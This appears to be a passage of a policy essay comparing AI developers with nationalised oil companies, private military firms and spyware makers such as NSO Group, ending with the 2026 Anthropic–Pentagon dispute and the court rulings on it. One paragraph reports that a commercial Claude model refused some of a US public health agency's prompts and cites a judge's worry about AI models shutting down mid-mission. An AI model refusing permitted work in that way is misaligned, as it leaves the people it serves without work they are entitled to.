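The British navy enforced an embargo on Iranian oil. Two years later the American and British intelligence services, the CIA and MI6, overthrew Mossadegh. In 1954 the shah reversed the nationalisation and set up a consortium that brought in American, British and French companies.

Kobrin (1985), in *Diffusion as an Explanation of Oil Nationalization*, argues that the nationalizations in Mexico and Iran discouraged other governments from following because both cases showed that the companies could cut a country off from world markets. A government could seize the wells, but it still needed someone to ship, refine and buy the oil. Iran's government also faced hostility from the company's home state.

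### How Washington helped Aramco

Saudi Arabia took a different course. In 1948 its government asked Aramco, the American-owned company that produced its oil, whether the income tax Aramco paid to the United States could go to Saudi Arabia instead. In December 1950 the government and Aramco agreed to split the company's profits equally through a new Saudi income tax.

The US Treasury let Aramco subtract its Saudi income tax from the tax it owed at home, as Cookenboo (1974) explains in *Implications of Current House of Representatives Action to Amend*. For example, a company that owed $40 million in American tax and paid $40 million in Saudi income tax would owe nothing in America, so its total bill would stay at $40 million. American taxpayers therefore bore much of the cost of satisfying the Saudi king. Cookenboo defends the arrangement on the grounds that the Treasury treated Canadian and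 British income taxes the same way. Time's *Gushing profits, big tax breaks and divided loyalties* later reported that 85 percent of Aramco's payments to Saudi Arabia counted as income tax, so the tax break grew whenever the Saudis raised their prices.

Washington had helped the oil companies for decades by then. *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, a chapter of a 1975 Senate subcommittee report, recounts how American diplomats pressed Britain in the 1920s to let American companies into Iraq. In 1943, Roosevelt approved direct wartime aid to the Saudi king after lobbying by Aramco's owners, who feared that Britain would otherwise take over their concession, the right to produce Saudi oil.

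The Roosevelt administration then tried to buy Aramco. The military chiefs considered government control of Saudi oil urgent for national security, and Roosevelt set up a public corporation to acquire the company. The owners refused to sell all of their shares, and refused again when the government asked for only a third.

This is probably the closest oil precedent for nationalising an AI developer. During a world war, a home state failed to get even a minority stake in a company that depended on its protection. However, the government offered to buy the shares and never tried to seize them, so the failure is better evidence of what it was willing to do than of what it had the power to do. The government also couldn't be sure of keeping the oil, which was in another country, whereas most of the chips and staff of American AI developers are in the United States.

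### The takeovers of the 1970s

Kobrin argues that the 1971 takeovers in North Africa showed other governments that oil company boycotts no longer worked. Importing countries needed the oil badly, and producers could find other buyers. Saudi Arabia began taking over Aramco in 1974 and owned all of it by 1980. *Nationalizing Oil in the 1970s* reports that state-owned companies were then selling well over half of the crude oil on world markets. It concludes that control over reserves had proved more valuable than the companies' technology, managers and capital.

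These takeovers fit Vernon's theory much better than Mexico's does, though the companies had sunk their investments decades before governments acted. The change was in the ability of the companies and their home states to resist.

Host governments could also pressure a company to lobby its home state. In 1973 King Faisal of Saudi Arabia threatened to nationalise Aramco unless American policy changed. Aramco's four parent companies then campaigned for six months to reduce American support for Israel, as JTA's *Testimony Shows Aramco Officials Carried out Faisal’s Order* (1974) reported from a Senate inquiry.

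The companies that did best had allies. Eden and colleagues describe how Chile nationalised two American copper companies in 1971. Kennecott had built up allies in Chile and abroad and received nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had no allies in Chile and received nothing. In Canada, foreign oil companies defeated a national energy programme by getting help from the US government, moving their rigs out of the country and cancelling new investments. These cases support Gilpin's claim that multinationals depend on their home states, although the US government helped for its own reasons and stopped when those reasons changed, as it did in Mexico.

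### When are states most likely to nationalise?

In 2011, Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin published a statistical study of oil nationalisations. An earlier version, which they described on the economics site VoxEU, covered 73 seizures of foreign oil companies between 1960 and 2002. Governments were more likely to seize companies when oil prices were high and when courts, parliaments or elections did little to restrain leaders. The pattern also held within individual countries, so it didn't only reflect differences between oil-rich dictatorships and other countries.

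High oil prices lead governments to seize oil companies, even though they could raise taxes instead and let the more efficient private company keep working. Guriev and his co-authors explain that the government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer, so the company can rely only on the government's wish for future investment. When the price jumps, the immediate gain from seizure may be worth more than everything the government would lose later.

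Mahdavi's 2014 study of 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005 uses a different measure of nationalisation, the founding of a majority state-owned oil company. In an ordinary year, a typical country had about a 1 percent chance of nationalising. An extreme price rise, three standard deviations above the trend, increased this to about 4 percent. Joining OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, increased it from 1 percent to just under 5 percent. Mahdavi used OPEC membership as a rough sign of "resource nationalism", the feeling that foreigners are taking an unfair share of a country's natural wealth. The chance was less than 1 percent for full democracies and 3 percent for full autocracies. Governments were also more likely to nationalise soon after others had, presumably because retaliation had become less likely.

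In *Power Grab* (2020), Mahdavi extended the data to 187 countries over 116 years and distinguished owning an oil industry from running it. The book's main finding is that insecure leaders are more likely to take over production, because they need money quickly and worry less about long-term losses. Taking over production also tends to bring in more revenue and keep leaders in power longer. Bauerle Danzman, Weinthal and colleagues (2021) discuss the book in a *Book Review Roundtable*.

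The reviewers raised good objections. A company may refuse to renegotiate with a weak leader because it expects a successor soon, so the leader may seize the industry only after failing to get a better deal. Iraq also counts against the theory, since the government that nationalised its oil was more stable than those before it. Running an industry doesn't guarantee control of its income. After Iran's shah took over production in 1973, Western companies largely kept him from selling the oil on the open market.

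The contrast between Iran and Saudi Arabia shows that a few cases can't easily settle when states take control. Mahdavi's 2014 article attributes the contrast to the unfair share of revenue Iran received. *Why Nationalize?*, a chapter of *Power Grab* (Mahdavi 2020), puts more weight on the weakness of Iran's regime. Both explanations fit the two cases, and so does a third, that the British government was more stubborn than Aramco.

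### Does the bargain obsolesce for AI?

A data centre is a sunk investment like an oil field, because its owner can't move the buildings or power lines. But its hardware loses value quickly. At the growth rate that Pilz and colleagues found for company-owned machines, a machine seized today would have about a seventh of the leading machine's performance in two years, whereas oil left in the ground stays just as useful.

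Model files are much easier to move than a pipeline, since a company can copy them to another country over the internet if the law and its security staff allow it. Models also go out of date, so a government that seized the best one would need the engineers to stay and keep improving it. Venezuela's oil industry lost many of its skilled foreign workers around the time it was nationalised in the 1970s, and it became less productive, even though oil technology changes far more slowly than AI.

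AI developers therefore look more like the high-technology manufacturers that Eden and colleagues discuss. Studies of those manufacturers found that governments usually did not gain bargaining power over them after they invested, because their knowledge was hard to copy and governments wanted the next investment. In Mexico's car industry, the government had the most bargaining power when foreign companies were trying to enter the market, and lost some of it once local suppliers depended on those companies. By analogy, a government may get the best terms from an AI developer before its armed forces and agencies rely on the company's models.

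Constant reinvestment may not protect AI developers, for two reasons. First, Guriev's argument implies that a government may seize a company despite long-term losses if the immediate gain is large enough, as it would be with a model that gave a decisive military advantage. Second, AI systems may come to do most AI research. A government that seized the models and chips would then have much of the research workforce too, so the threat of resignations would matter less.

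The United States is also in a much stronger position than most governments that hosted oil companies, because it is both home and host to the leading AI developers. If Anthropic objected to a seizure, no foreign navy would impose an embargo on its behalf, and export controls could stop it from moving its models abroad. A smaller country that seized a local data centre would face the kind of retaliation Mexico and Iran did, since the developer could cut off access to its models and Washington could cut off the supply of chips.

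### Should governments nationalise AI developers?

Schneier and Sanders want the US government to take over AI developers if investors abandon them. The journalist Spencer Ackerman doesn't want to wait for that. His *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) argues that a few very rich people control something like a weapon of mass destruction and that the public should take it from them without payment. He calls this a question of sovereignty and proposes using the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026. As part of his evidence, he cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent.

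If that estimate is even roughly right, the case for more public control over AI is strong. But seizure might not reduce the danger, since the government could race ahead with the same technology.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes both "hard" nationalisation, where the government owns AI companies outright, and "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that competition is how an economy discovers which ideas work, and that officials who co-owned AI companies would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support. He would deal with the risks through general regulation and broad taxes.

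The history of oil partly supports Thierer. Guriev and his co-authors note that past expropriations reduced output and national income, and SAIS ISEP, an energy policy group at Johns Hopkins University, warns that a government may get a larger share of a shrinking total. The losses could be greater in AI, which depends more on new ideas. But slower innovation is a weak objection for people who want nationalisation because they think AI is advancing too fast.

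Ackerman's plan to pay nothing would also conflict with the Takings Clause of the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment. The government may take private property for public use, including company shares, but must pay "just compensation". A president acting alone would face a further obstacle, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

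Compensation might cost a government less than it seems. In *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, Porcaro (2026) imagines a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could take all of them for $200 million, or take 51 percent for $102 million and still choose the board. The remaining shareholders might sue, but their case would be weaker if the government ran the business much as before.

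Anthropic's structure could make it even cheaper for the government to take control. In the documents for its 2026 share offering, the company described two special shares with no claim on its profits. One lets a trust appoint most of the board, and the other gives a company owned by the founders 50.1 percent of the shareholder votes. Porcaro points out that the government could control Anthropic by seizing just these two shares, perhaps for far less than the $1.4 trillion valuation the company hoped for.

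American courts generally measure compensation by what the owner loses, not by what the government gains, which favours a low price. But control of such a valuable company is worth something, and no court has ruled on a seizure like this. Porcaro also expects lawsuits and thinks engineers might leave. The government could then own a controlling share of a company that was rapidly losing value.

The government could avoid much of this trouble by gaining influence through contracts and oversight, a milder form of soft nationalisation than buying shares. It might pay for priority access to models, station inspectors inside the company, or require approval before a release. Courts rarely treat rules like these as takings, even when they reduce a company's profits, so the government would usually owe no compensation. In 1943 Texaco's chairman proposed a similar arrangement for Aramco, in which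 the company would set aside oil for the government to buy cheaply in return for aid to the Saudi king. The State Department preferred that kind of deal to ownership.

Oversight can also become a way to take control. In 2006 Shell had to sell a majority stake in Sakhalin-2, a Russian oil project, to the state-controlled company Gazprom after an environmental agency threatened its licence. A government that could block an AI developer's next model would have similar leverage, and might use it to get concessions unrelated to safety.

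## What do spyware firms and private armies show about selling strategic capabilities?

For most of the twentieth century, a government that wanted soldiers or spying tools relied mainly on its own army and intelligence services, or on an ally's. Since about 1990, private companies have sold these capabilities to governments that couldn't develop their own. AI developers are more like these companies than like oil companies in one respect, because they may keep some control over their product after selling it. For example, a security company can withdraw its soldiers, and a software company can switch off a server.

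### Three kinds of control over force

In *The Market for Force* (2005), the political scientist Deborah Avant distinguished three kinds of control over armed force. Functional control depends on how effectively the force defends the state's interests. Political control depends on who decides when and how to use it. Social control depends on whether its use respects wider values, such as human rights and the laws of war. Avant argued that a market for force creates unavoidable trade-offs for anyone who tries to control that force, so a government may gain one kind of control and lose another.

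Sierra Leone's government made such a trade in 1995. As rebels approached the capital, Freetown, it hired Executive Outcomes, a South African company staffed mostly by veterans of apartheid-era special forces. With a few hundred men and some helicopters, the company drove the rebels back within weeks and retook the main diamond fields, which the country's own army had failed to do. The government gained a large amount of functional control but now depended on foreigners for its survival. The company left in January 1997 under a peace agreement, and soldiers overthrew the president that May. Opinion on social control was divided, since many Freetown residents welcomed the company, while critics objected to its reported links with diamond mining.

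South Africa's new democratic government disliked having these veterans fight abroad for pay. In 1998 a law required them to get the government's permission, and Executive Outcomes closed soon afterwards. But the veterans still had their skills. In 2004 Simon Mann, a former associate of the company, set out with about 70 men to overthrow the president of Equatorial Guinea. Zimbabwean authorities arrested them when their plane stopped in Harare to collect weapons.

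The American company Blackwater was hired to guard US diplomats in Iraq, and it kept them alive. But in September 2007 its guards opened fire in Nisour Square in Baghdad and killed 17 Iraqi civilians. Iraqi courts couldn't try them, because the American-led occupation had exempted contractors from Iraqi law. Iraq's government wanted the company out, but the State Department renewed its contract in 2008 because it had no other way to protect its staff. Iraq refused Blackwater a licence the next year. An American jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020. Blackwater's home state thus had most of the political control over the company, even though the people its guards endangered lived in Iraq.

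### Wagner's mutiny

The Russian company Wagner fought in Ukraine from 2014 and later in Syria, Libya, the Central African Republic and Mali. Private military companies were illegal in Russia, which let the government deny responsibility for what Wagner did. Wagner was useful to Moscow, capturing the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut in May 2023 with tens of thousands of recruits from Russian prisons and enormous loss of life. There was almost no social control over its fighters. UN investigators concluded that Malian troops and foreign fighters killed at least 500 people in the Malian town of Moura in 2022. Witnesses and Western governments identified the foreign fighters as Wagner's.

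Political control of Wagner depended on the relationship between President Putin and the group's head, Yevgeny Prigozhin. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered volunteer units to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Wagner's independence. Prigozhin refused. On 24 June his men occupied a military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, shot down several Russian aircraft and drove towards Moscow. They stopped about 200 kilometres from the city after Belarus's president negotiated a deal.

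The state was lenient at first, dropping the charges and letting Prigozhin leave for Belarus, although he kept travelling to Russia. Putin then said publicly that the state had paid Wagner about 86 billion roubles, roughly $1 billion, in a single year. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months after the mutiny. American officials suspected an assassination, which the Kremlin denied. The defence ministry absorbed many of Wagner's fighters, and its Africa Corps took over much of the group's work abroad.

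The East India Company, with a much larger army, never turned it on the British government. Part of the difference is that Wagner had no secure legal position to lose. The arrangement that let Moscow deny responsibility for Wagner also left it without enforceable rights, and Prigozhin seems to have concluded that he would lose everything if he waited. One mutiny can't establish a general rule, but it suggests that a state takes a risk when it lets a private force grow and only later tries to control it. Wagner also clearly fails the survival criterion, because it relied on the state for money and ammunition.

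### Israel's control over NSO Group

Private companies now also sell tools for breaking into phones. The best known, Pegasus, is made by the Israeli company NSO Group and can give a government access to a phone's messages, microphone and camera. Some versions are "zero-click", meaning they can infect a phone without its owner opening a link.

NSO can't export its Pegasus spyware without a licence from Israel's defence ministry. Israel reportedly has a veto over NSO's customers and has long used access to Pegasus as a diplomatic tool, according to *NSO Group had 'full access' to data collected through spyware* (Smalley, 2026). Ronen Bergman and Mark Mazzetti reported in the New York Times in 2022 that Mexico and Panama shifted towards Israel in important United Nations votes after getting Pegasus. Both countries may have had other reasons too, and governments don't announce that they have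 traded votes for spyware.

A state can also use its licensing power to discourage restraint. After the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, NSO paused its contract with Saudi Arabia. Israeli officials then pressed it to resume, as Smalley recounts. On the four-part test, NSO had a capability that states wanted, and its sales affected what those states did, but it had little independence from its home state.

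NSO says it sells to governments for investigating terrorism and serious crime, but the record of targets is much broader. WhatsApp sued the company in 2019, alleging that NSO had tried to infect about 1,400 devices and that the targets included more than 100 journalists and human rights defenders (Space War, *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage*, 2019). According to the digital rights group Access Now, the targets were in 20 countries. In Poland, prosecutors allege that the previous government used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Donald Tusk, the former opposition politician who is now prime minister, says they included his wife, daughter and lawyer.

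Poland's investigation also found that the government had bought a system it didn't fully control. Prosecutors said NSO kept exclusive control of the server module that infected phones and could change the software remotely during operations, according to Smalley's *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* (2026). Data travelled through servers abroad. Tusk says NSO had "full access" to the data, but prosecutors found only that the company had the technical means to access it, with no proof that it read material from any particular case. In February 2026, prosecutors had already charged two former heads of security agencies with approving the system despite knowing of legal shortcomings. Both deny wrongdoing, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland charges former security chiefs over use of Pegasus spyware* (2026).

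### Blacklisting, lawsuits and new owners

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli spyware company, Candiru, on its Entity List. American companies need a licence to export to anyone on the list, and officials would start from a "presumption of denial" for these two, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). The listing limits what NSO can buy from the United States but doesn't forbid other governments from buying Pegasus.

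WhatsApp's lawsuit went further because it concerned the hacking itself. NSO argued that it shared the legal immunity of the governments it served. American courts rejected this in 2020 and 2021, holding that a private company could not claim a state's sovereign immunity even if it acted as a state's agent (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group lawsuit re hacking WhatsApp users*).

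The court ruled for WhatsApp in late 2024, and in 2025 a jury awarded it about $444,000 in compensation and $167 million in punitive damages. Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled the punitive award excessive and cut it to about $4 million, nine times the compensation (Kovacs, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*, 2025). She also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and its users. NSO had said such an order could put it out of business, but in December 2025 Hamilton refused to suspend the order during the appeal (MLex, *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction*, 2025). The appeal, which also challenges liability and damages, was before a federal appeals court in May 2026 (Knight Institute, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, 2026).

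Enforcing the order has been difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp's parent, Meta, asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt over new phishing attempts. A Meta investigator had linked 23 WhatsApp accounts to NSO, but Meta withheld details of its methods so that spyware makers couldn't learn to evade them. Hamilton ruled in October that the evidence was not clear and convincing (Smalley 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Individual victims have done worse than WhatsApp. In September a court dismissed a suit against NSO by journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation, who plan to appeal (Knight Institute, *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*).

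Meanwhile, NSO's finances suffered. Its lenders had lent it roughly $500 million, but in October 2025 American investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds agreed to buy the company for only several tens of millions, according to Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors*. The new chairman, David Friedman, was US ambassador to Israel in Trump's first term, and Calcalist expected his appointment to help NSO get off the blacklist. CyberScoop reported that NSO also argued in court that WhatsApp's injunction would prevent the US government from using NSO's products, which suggests that NSO hopes to win the government as a customer.

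NSO remained under Israeli control after a US investment firm acquired it. The company told reporters that its headquarters and core operations would stay in Israel under the defence ministry's supervision (SC Media's *US investment firm acquires NSO Group*). It was still on the US blacklist in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026).

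NSO's spyware also remained in use. *Targeting Democracy* (2026), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, found with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus that year to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of Serbia's student protests. eSecurity Planet's *AdFection Zero-Click Spyware Attack Hits Al Jazeera* (2026) reports that Citizen Lab also traced infections with Candiru's spyware at the broadcaster to targeted advertisements. Five years of American pressure had made NSO poorer and changed its owners but had not ended the abuse.

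### Whom do the international rules bind?

Governments have responded to both markets mostly with voluntary rules. Seventeen states endorsed the Montreux Document on private military companies in 2008, after negotiations led by Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross. It sets out the binding duties that states already have under international law when they hire such companies, host their operations or serve as their home. It adds about seventy good practices, such as checking a company's record before granting a licence, but no new legal duties.

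The first endorsers included Angola, Iraq, Sierra Leone, South Africa and the United States, so the document reached most of the governments that had dealt with Executive Outcomes and Blackwater. Russia, Wagner's home state, did not join. A separate code for companies followed in 2010, and the State Department later required its guard contractors to belong to the code's association. A voluntary rule can constrain companies in this way if a large customer insists on it, but Wagner's main customer had no wish to do so. Avant saw potential for only "modest improvements" from regulation, according to a lecture announcement, University of Notre Dame's *The Market for Force* (2012).

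Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to do something similar for commercial hacking tools. It produced a code of practice for governments in 2025, which 27 countries have signed. In November 2026 it added guidelines under which companies should vet customers, build in technical safeguards, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that only 14 of the 43 governments at the conference endorsed the guidelines, though the United States was one of them. The guidelines carry no penalties and rely on governments to apply pressure as buyers and licensers, yet some of those governments bought the spyware that caused the scandals.

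Israel, the state with the most direct authority over NSO, did not sign the 2025 code when it opened. Some participants also complained that Britain and France wanted to limit other countries' access while promoting their own spyware industries.

Access Now had asked for mandatory "kill switches", which would let a seller disable a tool after misuse. Other advocates quoted in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) want binding conditions on government purchases and compensation for victims. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said a more basic gap is that nobody systematically tracks whether governments carry out their commitments.

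### Which lessons apply to AI developers?

The experience with export licences applies well to AI, because a home state that licenses a technology will probably use the licences for diplomacy too. In 2026 the Trump administration greatly relaxed AI export controls on the United Arab Emirates, and *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the United States got in return. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A government that relies on foreign AI should therefore expect its access to depend on its relations with the developer's home state, even if its contract guarantees access.

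Resale is a problem in the markets for both spyware and AI chips. Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024) mapped 435 companies, investors and other participants in the spyware market across 42 countries. Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) found that brokers and resellers are essential to the trade but so opaque that current policy largely misses them. AI chips also move through intermediaries. In November 2026 the US government restricted exports to seven Southeast Asian companies amid suspicions that chips were reaching China, and lawmakers asked why it had taken so long (International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026)).

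Models differ from chips in this respect because a developer can cut off a reseller's account, unless it has released the model's weights. The developer therefore already has the kill switch that Access Now wanted from spyware companies. But as Poland's experience shows, a government that sends secrets to a foreign developer's servers has to trust both the developer and its home state.

Skilled staff can take a capability with them when they leave, as the veterans of Executive Outcomes did. In 2021, three former American intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay about $1.7 million over hacking services they had provided for a company in the United Arab Emirates without an export licence. AI engineers also often move between rivals, and several OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. But they still need enormous amounts of compute to build a frontier model, whereas a few good hackers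 can do serious damage with ordinary computers. Control over chips therefore gives governments some protection against departing AI staff that they never had against mercenaries or hackers.

### Where does the comparison fail?

NSO sells one kind of tool, and only to governments. In 2021 it reported having 60 customers in 40 countries, so an official could in principle examine every sale. AI developers sell a general-purpose tool to companies, governments and hundreds of millions of individuals, so requiring a licence for each customer would be impractical. A government could still license the largest deployments or sales to foreign armed forces.

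Misuse of a general tool is also harder to define. Breaking into a journalist's phone is a recognisable abuse, but the same AI system can find a software flaw for someone who wants to fix it or for someone who wants to exploit it. Jones (2026), in *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe*, reports that researchers have tracked spies using Artex, an AI tool for testing a network's defences, in several espionage campaigns. A ban on selling hacking tools would not settle whether a company may sell such a product.

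The difference in customers also affects how independent the seller can be. NSO needed government buyers and Israeli licences for almost all of its business. An AI developer with millions of private customers can survive losing a government contract, so its rules for government customers are more credible than NSO's promises. But the developer's home state can still threaten its private business, for instance by restricting exports or pressing other companies to stop buying from it.

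## Who wins when a government and an AI developer clash?

In early 2026 the US government targeted Anthropic's private business as well as its defence contracts because the company refused to let the armed forces use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. In June the government put export controls on two Anthropic models. In December journalists reported that the government had asked several developers to stop research on code-breaking.

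### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Their relations with Anthropic were good until the end of 2025, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of the lawsuits over the dispute. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

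Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human deciding. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, because it couldn't see what the military asked Claude and couldn't alter or switch off a model the military had installed.

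In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written with AI in mind. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records on millions of people but have too few analysts to read them, whereas an AI system could read them all.

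On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have weakened a rule meant for all suppliers. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he said that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

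### Blacklisting or compulsion

At the meeting, Hegseth threatened that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for military systems and the second that it was essential to them. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the district court's order, later took this contradiction as a sign that the government did not really fear sabotage. The threats make more sense as bargaining, because either one would have hurt the company if it refused.

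The Defense Production Act's power to put government orders first may not have given Hegseth what he wanted. A company may reject a priority order under the regulations if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that the two restrictions were regular terms and that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude. The government could have replied that the model would be the same, and that Congress passed the act so that national defence could override a seller's preferences. Hegseth never invoked the act, so no court ruled on these arguments.

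Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the department was asking for. He had already offered several times to help it move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Defense Department and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. This would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as accounting.

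Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. In an internal memo that leaked a few days later, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". His judgement should be treated with some caution, since he was writing about a competitor that had just taken over a customer. Whether or not the safeguards were meaningful, the agreement gave the Pentagon an alternative supplier when it needed one.

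The government didn't behave as if Anthropic were a saboteur. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary who had led the negotiations. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here." In April, Anthropic offered government agencies its new Mythos model for finding and fixing software flaws. According to news reports cited by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency and NASA soon began deploying it.

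### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The best argument for the Pentagon is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, and Congress can change the law or withhold money, but the public has no say in who runs Anthropic. A private restriction could also do harm at a bad moment. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An officer facing an incoming attack can't wait for a supplier to pick up the phone. (Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its two restrictions.)

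The argument for Anthropic begins with the ordinary freedom to decline a sale. The company also knew more than the department about how Claude fails, so its warning about weapons was useful even to people who disliked its politics. "Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because government lawyers are usually the first to decide what the law permits, often in secret, and a court may not review their reasoning for years.

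These principles conflict less than the two sides suggested. A government can decide how to fight and can buy from a supplier that accepts its terms, while a company can decide what it will sell. Lin's ruling was compatible with both principles, since she wrote that the department was free to pick another AI supplier but not to punish Anthropic for criticising it.

The conflict is much harder to resolve if no other supplier can do the job, because refusing to sell then amounts to a veto. Hegseth said in February that he had plenty of other suppliers. But if only one company had a model that could stop an attack on the power grid, the case for compelling it to sell would be strong, though Congress would be better placed to authorise this than a cabinet secretary with a three-day deadline.

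### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in March. It had to bring two cases because Hegseth had based the designation on two laws that Congress had assigned to different courts.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court that hears a challenge first | A district court | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
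| Broadest verb in the definition | "Subvert" | "Manipulate" |
| Ruling in 2026 | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 25 September |

Congress wrote Section 3252 after lawmakers became worried in 2010 that global supply chains had left military computers open to attack. Lin held that the law didn't fit a company that had openly stated its terms and couldn't tamper with its product after delivery. By then the government had conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The department also admitted procedural errors. The law allows exclusion only if milder measures won't work, but Lin found nothing in the department's files showing which ones it had considered.

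The government's remaining claim was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. In his memo, Michael had attributed the growing risk partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She also ruled that Section 3252 gave Hegseth no power to keep Anthropic out of other agencies or to forbid contractors' unrelated dealings with it.

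Two of the three appeals judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, held that the second law, which dates from 2018, doesn't require a bad motive. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), they took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, so a supplier could be a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, an openly stated restriction can count as a supply chain risk.

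The majority accepted that the restrictions could endanger operations. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of a mission. This worry applies better to a model trained to refuse certain requests than to a clause in a contract. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. But the armed forces used a separate version and tested each new model before using it.

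Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had been thinking of "nefarious actors" who use deception. She pointed out that under the majority's reading, any contractor able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable is automatically a supply chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, agrees with her, though its members would benefit if she were right. Her reading still seems better, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, and courts often read a general word in light of the words around it.

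The wording of the two laws explains only part of the difference. Lin and the appeals majority also disagreed about the facts, since the majority rejected the claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its views. Lin agreed that courts owe the government deference on national security but thought the government's conduct had undermined its explanation, while the majority was more willing to accept that explanation.

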